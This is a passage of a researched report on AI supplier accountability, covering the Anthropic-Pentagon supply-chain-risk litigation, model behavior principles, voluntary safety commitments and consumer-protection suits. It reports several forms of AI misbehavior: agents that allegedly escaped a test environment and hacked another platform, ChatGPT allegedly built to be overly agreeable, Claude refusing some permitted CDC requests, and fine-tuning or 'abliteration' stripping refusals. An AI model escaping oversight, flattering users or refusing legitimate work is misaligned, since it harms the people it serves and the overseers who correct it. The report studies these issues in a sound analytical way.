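| What it supplied | Storage and AI services in its own data centers | A model that others run |
| What it could see | The account, the services bought, the amount and location of storage | The contract, customers' feedback and what business partners told it |
| What it could not see | The contents of files, under its privacy commitments | Prompts and risk scores |
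| What it could stop | The unit's access, at any time | Only the supply of future models |

The two prohibitions were therefore only promises. In the order's words, Anthropic was "incapable of enforcing" them technologically.

By the summer the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in the next version. At a hearing on July 30, government lawyers said that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, the Associated Press reported. The difficulty is real, but it applies equally to the OpenAI and Google models that the department was adopting to replace Claude. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind.

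### Who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable?

The Pentagon argues, partly on democratic grounds, that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may decline the government's business. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the uncertainty created when the vendor of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses."

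According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. A commander would not want to wait on such a call during a missile attack, because the delay could be dangerous even if Anthropic always agreed.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could have grave consequences. It argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei told the department that Anthropic based these judgments on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's military expertise.

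The first reason is more persuasive coming from a supplier because it concerns the limits of the supplier's own product, as DuPont's warning about Teflon did. Whether surveillance law is out of date is a political question, and Anthropic has no more authority on it than anyone else.

But a company does not need special authority to decline a sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, and Hegseth said he had many to choose from. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Two courts have given different answers on whether the government may punish a supplier for refusing.

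### Two designations and two courts

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and each had to be challenged in a different court.

The older law, section 3252, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. On March 26, Lin blocked the designation under that law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban while the case continued. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

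She held that the law covers covert sabotage, not a company's open insistence on contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth never explained which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, rather than the department's intelligence chief. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a deal, writing, "I think we are very close here."

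Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judgment did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers.

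Under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026).

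The 2018 law covers anyone who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority did not read this language as requiring bad intent. To "manipulate" could mean to control skillfully, and to "deny" could mean to decline to allow. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

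Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing to enforce a restriction the department considers unreasonable becomes a supply chain risk.

Her objection is hard to answer, because almost every software license declines to allow something. The majority's reading would also fit Microsoft's conduct better than Anthropic's. If Unit 8200 had been an American agency, Microsoft would have denied it use of a working system, while Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. The government's better point is that a developer can train its limits into a model. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. A military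 user could meet similar refusals at a worse moment, although testing the model beforehand should reveal many of them.

The courts also disagreed about whether the designation was constitutional. The appeals court found no violation, and the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to refused contract terms, "Not Its Speech." Lin had rejected that explanation, partly because the same limits had been in place for two years without anyone in the department calling them a security risk.

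For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's judgment blocks the other designation, the government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 the court had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

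### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

Neither court had to decide what a supplier owes the people a military watches or attacks. The main international standard on that question is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not binding law, but they ask companies to respect internationally recognized human rights even where national law demands less, so permitting "all lawful uses" would not ensure that a supplier meets them.

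The Principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm. A company causes harm if its own actions are enough to produce the harm, as when a cloud provider reads customers' private messages and publishes them. It contributes to harm if it helps or encourages someone else to do harm. It is directly linked to harm if a customer uses its product to do harm but the company has not contributed.

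Under the Principles, a company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so and help provide a remedy, such as compensation. A company that is only linked to harm should try to prevent or reduce it, but the Principles do not require it to compensate anyone. John Ruggie, who wrote the Principles, later described contributing to harm and being linked to it as parts of a continuum. To decide where a company falls, he would consider how far it enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known, and what it did to reduce the danger.

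On these criteria, Microsoft was at least linked to the surveillance if the journalists' account is right. Whether it contributed depends largely on what its staff knew. The Guardian reported that Microsoft engineers had worked with Unit 8200 on security for the unit's part of the cloud. If the engineers knew the system was meant to hold the calls of a whole population, Microsoft was helping to build it. The case for contribution is weaker if they believed they were protecting ordinary military files, though a company that fails to ask an obvious question may still count as one that should have known.

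Anthropic's position is harder to judge because nobody has shown that the military broke either limit. The Washington Examiner, citing the Washington Post, reports that Claude helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of a campaign. That is about one target every 86 seconds, or about 14 minutes per target for each team if ten teams shared the work. What the teams did in those minutes determines whether this was human control or merely a person approving the machine's list, and Anthropic could not see it.

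Anthropic's rule on mass surveillance is also narrow by the standard of the Principles, since it protects only Americans and human rights belong to everyone. Microsoft says it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country. An American agency that used Claude to analyze millions of foreigners' phone calls might not break Anthropic's rule, even though it would be doing much the same thing that Unit 8200 reportedly did.

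### Leverage over a government

Leverage is a company's ability to change the behavior of whoever is doing the harm. Under the Principles, a company that has leverage should use it, and one that has too little should try to get more, for example by working with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how severe the harm is, how much the company depends on the customer and whether leaving would itself hurt people.

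Microsoft could close the unit's account with a few commands, which gave it considerable leverage, but much less if the unit could move its files to Amazon. Anthropic could not switch anything off, so its leverage depended on how badly the military wanted the next model. OpenAI's deal reduced that leverage within a day.

The government had far more leverage over Anthropic. The company's main agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the penalties together could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, because other customers would leave too. A smaller supplier facing losses that large might have accepted the department's terms.

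Suppliers would have more leverage if they acted together. If every leading developer refused to support autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could not replace one with another. But competitors that agree to refuse a customer may break antitrust law, and the Pentagon's complaint about democracy would be much stronger if a few companies jointly set limits for an elected government. Suppliers could instead ask Congress to write the limits into law, which would bind the military whichever model it used.

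The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, gives companies more practical advice in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). The guidance builds on a six-step process the OECD had already recommended to businesses in general. Under this process, a company should write responsible conduct into its policies, look for harms linked to its business, prevent or reduce them, check whether its measures work, report on them publicly and help provide a remedy where appropriate.

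For a cloud provider, the second step could mean examining intelligence agencies' accounts more closely than retailers' accounts. The fourth would mean checking months later whether the customer had reopened the same service under another account. The guidance is voluntary. Governments that follow the OECD's broader guidelines for multinational companies must set up offices to hear complaints, but these offices mostly mediate and cannot order a company to pay.

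Under the OECD's general guidance, leaving is a last resort in most cases, though a supplier may leave sooner when the harm is severe and the customer does nothing to stop it. A supplier can also withdraw only some of its services. Microsoft ended those connected with the alleged surveillance and kept its cybersecurity work, which may protect hospitals and banks as well as soldiers. Anthropic offered an orderly handover. Removing a targeting system in the middle of a war could lead to more mistaken strikes if its replacement is worse.

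### When the supplier knows, and when it cannot

Once a supplier has good evidence of a breach, it can ask the customer for an explanation, suspend the service involved and save its own records. It needs to do this quickly. Microsoft took seven weeks to act after the August report, and the data was reportedly moved out in the first few days. Microsoft could not reasonably have cut off a defense ministry based on a newspaper article alone, but it could have checked the Dutch storage bills within hours and demanded an answer the same week.

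A developer in Anthropic's position has fewer options. The companies that offered Claude on their platforms had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, so Anthropic might have to sue a business partner such as Palantir over a breach. Much of the evidence would be classified. Refusing to supply the next model would be simpler, but the military could keep using the old one until someone made it stop.

A supplier that cannot see a breach has only the customer's word, much like a chip seller relying on a checkbox the buyer ticked. Training the model to refuse forbidden tasks helps with obvious requests, but not much when an agency splits the work into pieces that look harmless. A model asked to translate one phone call cannot tell that the call is one of a million that day.

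A better check would be for someone with a security clearance, such as the department's inspector general, to review the prompts that Anthropic cannot see. The inspector could read a random sample of Claude's prompts and tell Anthropic only whether the limits had been kept. If 1 prompt in 100 involved mass surveillance, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one. But if 1 prompt in 100,000 ordered an autonomous strike, the same sample would have a more than 99 percent chance of including none. To check for rare and deadly uses, the inspector would have to examine the weapons connected to the model instead.

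Such an inspection needs the customer's consent, which a supplier is most likely to get before it delivers the model. If the customer refuses, the supplier can still decline the sale. If it sells the model anyway, it should at least not assure the public that the military is respecting the supplier's limits, because it has no way of knowing.

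## What suppliers publicly promise about AI behavior

Anthropic could tell the public what its policy forbade the military to do, but not whether the military obeyed. Suppliers make many other public promises, some much easier to keep. Several companies publish behavioral principles, which state how an AI system should act, such as being honest or refusing certain tasks. The US government has tried to impose principles through its contracts, but the companies below wrote their own.

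A supplier can promise to do something itself, such as test a model before release. It can promise how the model will behave in tests, for example that it will recommend an ambulance in at least 95 of 100 stroke cases. It can also say what it will do when it learns of misuse, or promise results in the world, such as better health care. To judge any of these promises, a customer needs to know whether the supplier controls what it promised, whether an outsider can check it, and what happens if the supplier breaks its word.

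### Nvidia and Microsoft

Nvidia's published promises are mostly about the models it develops, not its chips. Its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (2025) describes how the company scores a model from one to five according to its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. A model with the highest score needs approval from a committee, such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee. Nvidia also says it will not let customers of its fine-tuning service retrain frontier models at will without safeguards.

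Nvidia fully controls both matters. A customer can check whether the service blocks fine-tuning by trying to fine-tune a model, but nobody outside the company can easily find out whether the committee met or what it read first.

In the documentation for its downloadable models, Nvidia says that "Trustworthy AI is a shared responsibility." It tells firms that build on a model to make sure the model suits their industry and use, and to address "unforeseen product misuse," and it gives an address for reporting concerns. Most of this is reasonable, since Nvidia cannot see how a clinic uses a model it has downloaded. But nobody can prepare for misuse that is unforeseen, and the statement does not say what Nvidia will do with a report.

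Nvidia has resisted building controls into its chips, and neither document promises anything about the systems other companies run on them.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) requires the teams that build Microsoft's own AI products to assess a system's likely effects on people and tell customers under what conditions it works reliably. The Standard does not cover what customers run on computers they rent from Microsoft.

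When it published the Standard, Microsoft also announced that its face-analysis service would stop inferring people's emotions and that customers would have to apply to use facial recognition. The promise about emotions is unusually easy to check, because a customer can submit a photograph and see what the service returns. Microsoft's statement that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians is much harder to check. Although it is phrased as a promise about Microsoft's conduct, its truth depends on what customers do with their storage, which journalists had to uncover in the Israeli case.

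### OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave." *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganized the spec around five values for its models: serving what people actually intend, keeping harm to a minimum, being honest and open, helping people make their own decisions, and acting with care.

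The Spec also ranks instructions by who gives them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers (the firms this reference calls integrators) direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within both. The clinic's integrator could restrict the chatbot to triage, and a patient could decide what to ask it, but neither could remove OpenAI's firmest rules.

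Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the old and new texts line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the ranking largely unchanged. Under the new text, a model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the task, and should support human attempts to correct it or shut it down. But a rule about controlling and communicating side effects has moved from the highest level to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though the practical effect may be small. The change shows that a supplier can weaken a published promise by editing it, but outsiders can notice because OpenAI publishes dated versions.

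Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Rules are usually easier to test, because two examiners are more likely to agree on whether a model revealed a private address than on whether it showed good character.

Some of the constitution's rules are testable, including one that matters for the clinic. An integrator may narrow what Claude does, but Claude should still be willing to direct a user to emergency services, or give basic safety information, when someone's life is at risk. An instruction to avoid unnecessary ambulance calls should therefore not stop a Claude-based chatbot from sending an obvious stroke patient to hospital, which a tester could check in an afternoon. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialized models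 do not fully fit it. A hospital buying a specialized version should ask which principles apply.

Both documents mainly describe aims. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec. If a patient receives an answer that conflicts with the Spec, that therefore does not necessarily mean OpenAI lied.

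| Kind of promise | Example | Does the supplier control it? | Can an outsider check it? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own conduct | Nvidia reviews high-risk models before release | Yes | Rarely, without internal records | Criticism; legal action if the promise misled buyers |
| Tested behavior | Claude refers people in danger to emergency services | Largely, until someone modifies the model | Yes, with access to the model | Retraining; possible evidence of a defect or deception |
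| Response to misuse | A developer suspends customers who break its policy | Yes for a hosted model; hardly at all for downloaded weights | Only if the supplier reports what it did | Depends on whether the supplier promised to act |
| Results in the world | No mass surveillance with Microsoft's technology | Only partly | Sometimes, but often only through leaks | Often nothing beyond criticism |

Promises to act on misuse are often weaker than they look. Customer terms commonly say that a supplier "may" suspend an account, which allows the supplier to act but doesn't commit it to doing so. A more useful promise would be to answer every report of a dangerous medical error within two days, and to publish how many reports the supplier received and how many led to a correction.

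### How often models follow their principles

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested whether 16 models from six developers follow their developers' published principles. They took more than 100 statements from those principles, generated prompts to test each one, and used AI models to grade the replies. They found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. The graders included the developers' own models, because a company's model should at least satisfy the same company's grader.

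In a second experiment, *Stress-Testing Model Specs* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between two values, such as respecting a user's wishes and protecting the user from harm. Twelve leading models responded in substantially different ways to more than 70,000 of them. When the researchers checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the requests that produced strong disagreement.

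Some of those violations may reflect unclear wording in the document. The AI graders read the same text but often disagreed about whether a reply complied. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have answers too obvious to help much with hard cases. If careful readers cannot agree on what a principle requires, a customer will struggle to prove that the supplier broke it.

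Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages do not describe the models now on sale. They also used difficult or targeted prompts, which makes violations more common than in ordinary conversations. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that OpenAI ran its own tests of adherence to an earlier version of the Model Spec, using expert-reviewed prompts and a pilot study of more than 1,000 users. Early results showed improvement, but a customer relying on them has to trust the supplier's choice of questions.

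A model that follows a rule in 99.9 percent of 10 million conversations still breaks it in 10,000 of them. A developer that has measured this rate can honestly promise it, but can't promise that the model will follow the rule with a particular patient.

### After a customer fine-tunes the model

A customer who retrains a model can undo much of the safety behavior the developer tested. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to retrain GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with many dangerous requests it had refused before. Training on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened its refusals, though by less. Adding safety examples to the training data helped but did not fully restore the original behavior.

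The damage can spread well beyond the subject of the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights may be able to remove its refusals without training it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that 13 open-weight models relied on one pattern of internal activity when refusing requests. Erasing that pattern made the models stop refusing, with little effect on their other abilities. Programmers call this technique "abliteration."

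These experiments show that a developer cannot assume its test results still hold after a model is fine-tuned. They used older models and mostly measured refusals, so they do not show that fine-tuning on a clinic's records would make a model miss strokes. A careful developer would name the exact version in its promise and say that the promise covers only the unmodified model. If the customer fine-tunes on the developer's servers, the developer could also run the same 200 emergency cases before and after. It cannot do this for a downloaded copy, which is a good reason for the specialist firm that modifies the copy to make its own promise about the result.

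### From Seoul to Paris

Companies have also made joint promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and companies that also rent out computing, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Samsung, which makes memory chips, signed at the start, and Nvidia joined later. The commitments cover the development and deployment of advanced models, so they did not commit Samsung or Nvidia to anything about who buys their chips.

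Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to state which risks it would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits the company had set.

The deadline made part of this pledge easy to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research group METR, lists 12 of the 20 signatories, including Nvidia, as having published policies. The pledge set no penalty for the others. At the summit, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, participating organizations presented companies' frameworks offsite, in hotels around Paris. The promise to stop an intolerable model is much harder to check, because each company set its own limits and decides whether a model has crossed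 them.

Earlier pledges also had mixed results. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies' public disclosures against promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Outsiders cannot tell whether a low-scoring company failed to do the work or did it without publishing it.

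The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a copy published the next day, lists nine countries and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Most of the companies develop models. Microsoft is also a major cloud provider, and Hugging Face hosts other developers' models. Neither list includes Nvidia, Samsung, Amazon, Google or Meta.

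The declaration accepts responsibility "for all actors in the AI ecosystem, based on their role," but most of its specific duties fall on developers of frontier models. They commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down model operations "within their control," a limit that sensibly excludes downloaded models. Developers only "acknowledge the risk" of safeguards being removed, including by abliteration, and the importance of addressing it, which does not oblige them to do anything.

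The declaration sets no deadline like the one set in Seoul. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that it contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. That criticism is fair, but the promises to disclose known risks and publish test results in a standard format could become useful if the signatories agree on the format.

Stronger joint promises carry their own legal risk. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier" by slowing their development together, which the users say illegally restrained competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. An agreement to share warnings about a dangerous fault is easier to defend, because companies can share warnings and still compete.

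### Do principles only move the blame?

A skeptic would say upstream principles mainly reassure the public while someone else takes the risk. Suppose the developer's website says its model acts with care. The integrator then advertises a chatbot "built on a responsible model," and the clinic tells patients it uses responsible AI. Both rely on the developer's statement, and nobody has tested how the chatbot handles a stroke. When a patient is hurt, the developer points to its documentation, where it told the integrator to check that the model was suitable. Widder and Nafus heard much the same from the engineers they interviewed.

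A supplier can keep a narrow promise even if it never sees the clinic where the AI system is used. The developer could promise that a named version, without fine-tuning, recommends emergency care in at least 190 of 200 published stroke cases. It could also promise to warn every business customer within seven days if a later version scores lower. The integrator can repeat the test with its own instructions added. If the score drops to 140, both firms know to check those instructions.

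The skeptic is right that broad statements such as Nvidia's assign work to the customer without committing the supplier to much, but narrow promises like Microsoft's on emotion recognition did not shift the problem to anyone. The main danger of narrow promises is that suppliers will choose tests they expect to pass. A model could score 198 on the published cases and still miss strokes when patients write in Spanish. Customers should therefore help choose the cases, and some should stay secret so that developers cannot train on them.

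### How a promise becomes enforceable

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It generally has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt, so it can act on a claim before any accident happens.

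Precise claims are the easiest to enforce. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98 percent accurate. According to the agency, the tool was only 53 percent accurate in tests on general-purpose text. A vaguer claim, such as "AI you can trust," might have been allowed as "puffery," the legal term for sales talk that no reasonable buyer takes literally. Suppliers therefore have some legal reason to stay vague, but customers can counter this by refusing to buy without figures.

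Texas used its consumer-protection law against a supplier much like the clinic's. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a product that summarized patients' records, and claimed that it made severe errors at a rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably wrong. The company denied wrongdoing, and a 2024 settlement imposed no fine but required it to explain how it calculates such figures. Nobody had to show that a patient had been injured or determine which firm in the supply chain was to blame.

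Companies can also be sued over statements they make outside advertisements. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit over Nike's press releases and letters about working conditions at the factories that made its shoes. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. The case matters for AI suppliers because Nike was describing its supply chain, much of which other companies ran.

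A statement of intention such as the Model Spec is harder to challenge, because a company can sincerely want a model to behave well and fail. But the statement is false if the company never had the intention. For example, the Spec says models should not flatter users. If internal records showed that OpenAI knowingly trained a model to flatter users because it kept them online, a regulator could argue that the published principle was deceptive.

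The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 make a broader claim that its conduct did not match its statements. They allege that it designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, misled consumers about its safety and failed to disclose known risks (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). They want changes to the product, penalties and damages. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and other protections for young users, and added that "no system can be perfect" (Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). Such suits can be expensive. The states sued after Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026)).

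On the day the states sued, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered marketing materials as well as security records. The agency can use these documents to compare what each company told customers with what it knew. The investigation does not establish that either company deceived anyone.

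These laws help the public more than the injured patient. She cannot sue under the FTC Act herself. Many state laws let consumers sue, but they often require proof that a misleading statement influenced the consumer or caused a loss, which would be hard for her to show because she has probably never heard of the Model Spec. The clinic may have a better claim if it chose the model because of a false test score.

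### The California suit over advanced AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Their suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful:

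- letting AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence in most areas
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers
- deploying systems that their developers could lose control of

The groups also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from independently conducting or directing research into them (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*). No court had ruled on the suit when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

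The states accuse OpenAI of giving false reassurance, while the nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* says that the defendants "have been frank" about the danger. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. It also cites a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

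These warnings are good evidence that the companies foresaw a danger, but they do not show that developing a model is illegal. The plaintiffs will need to show that each practice breaks a law or is unfair. Private plaintiffs under this statute must also have lost money or property themselves. The California Supreme Court has held that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which may help the nonprofits.

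Treating every warning as an admission of wrongdoing would also discourage companies from publishing warnings. The complaint's argument is stronger when it cites actual incidents. It alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. OpenAI has since promised in the Paris Call to build ways of shutting down the models it controls, but these would not have helped before it discovered the escape.
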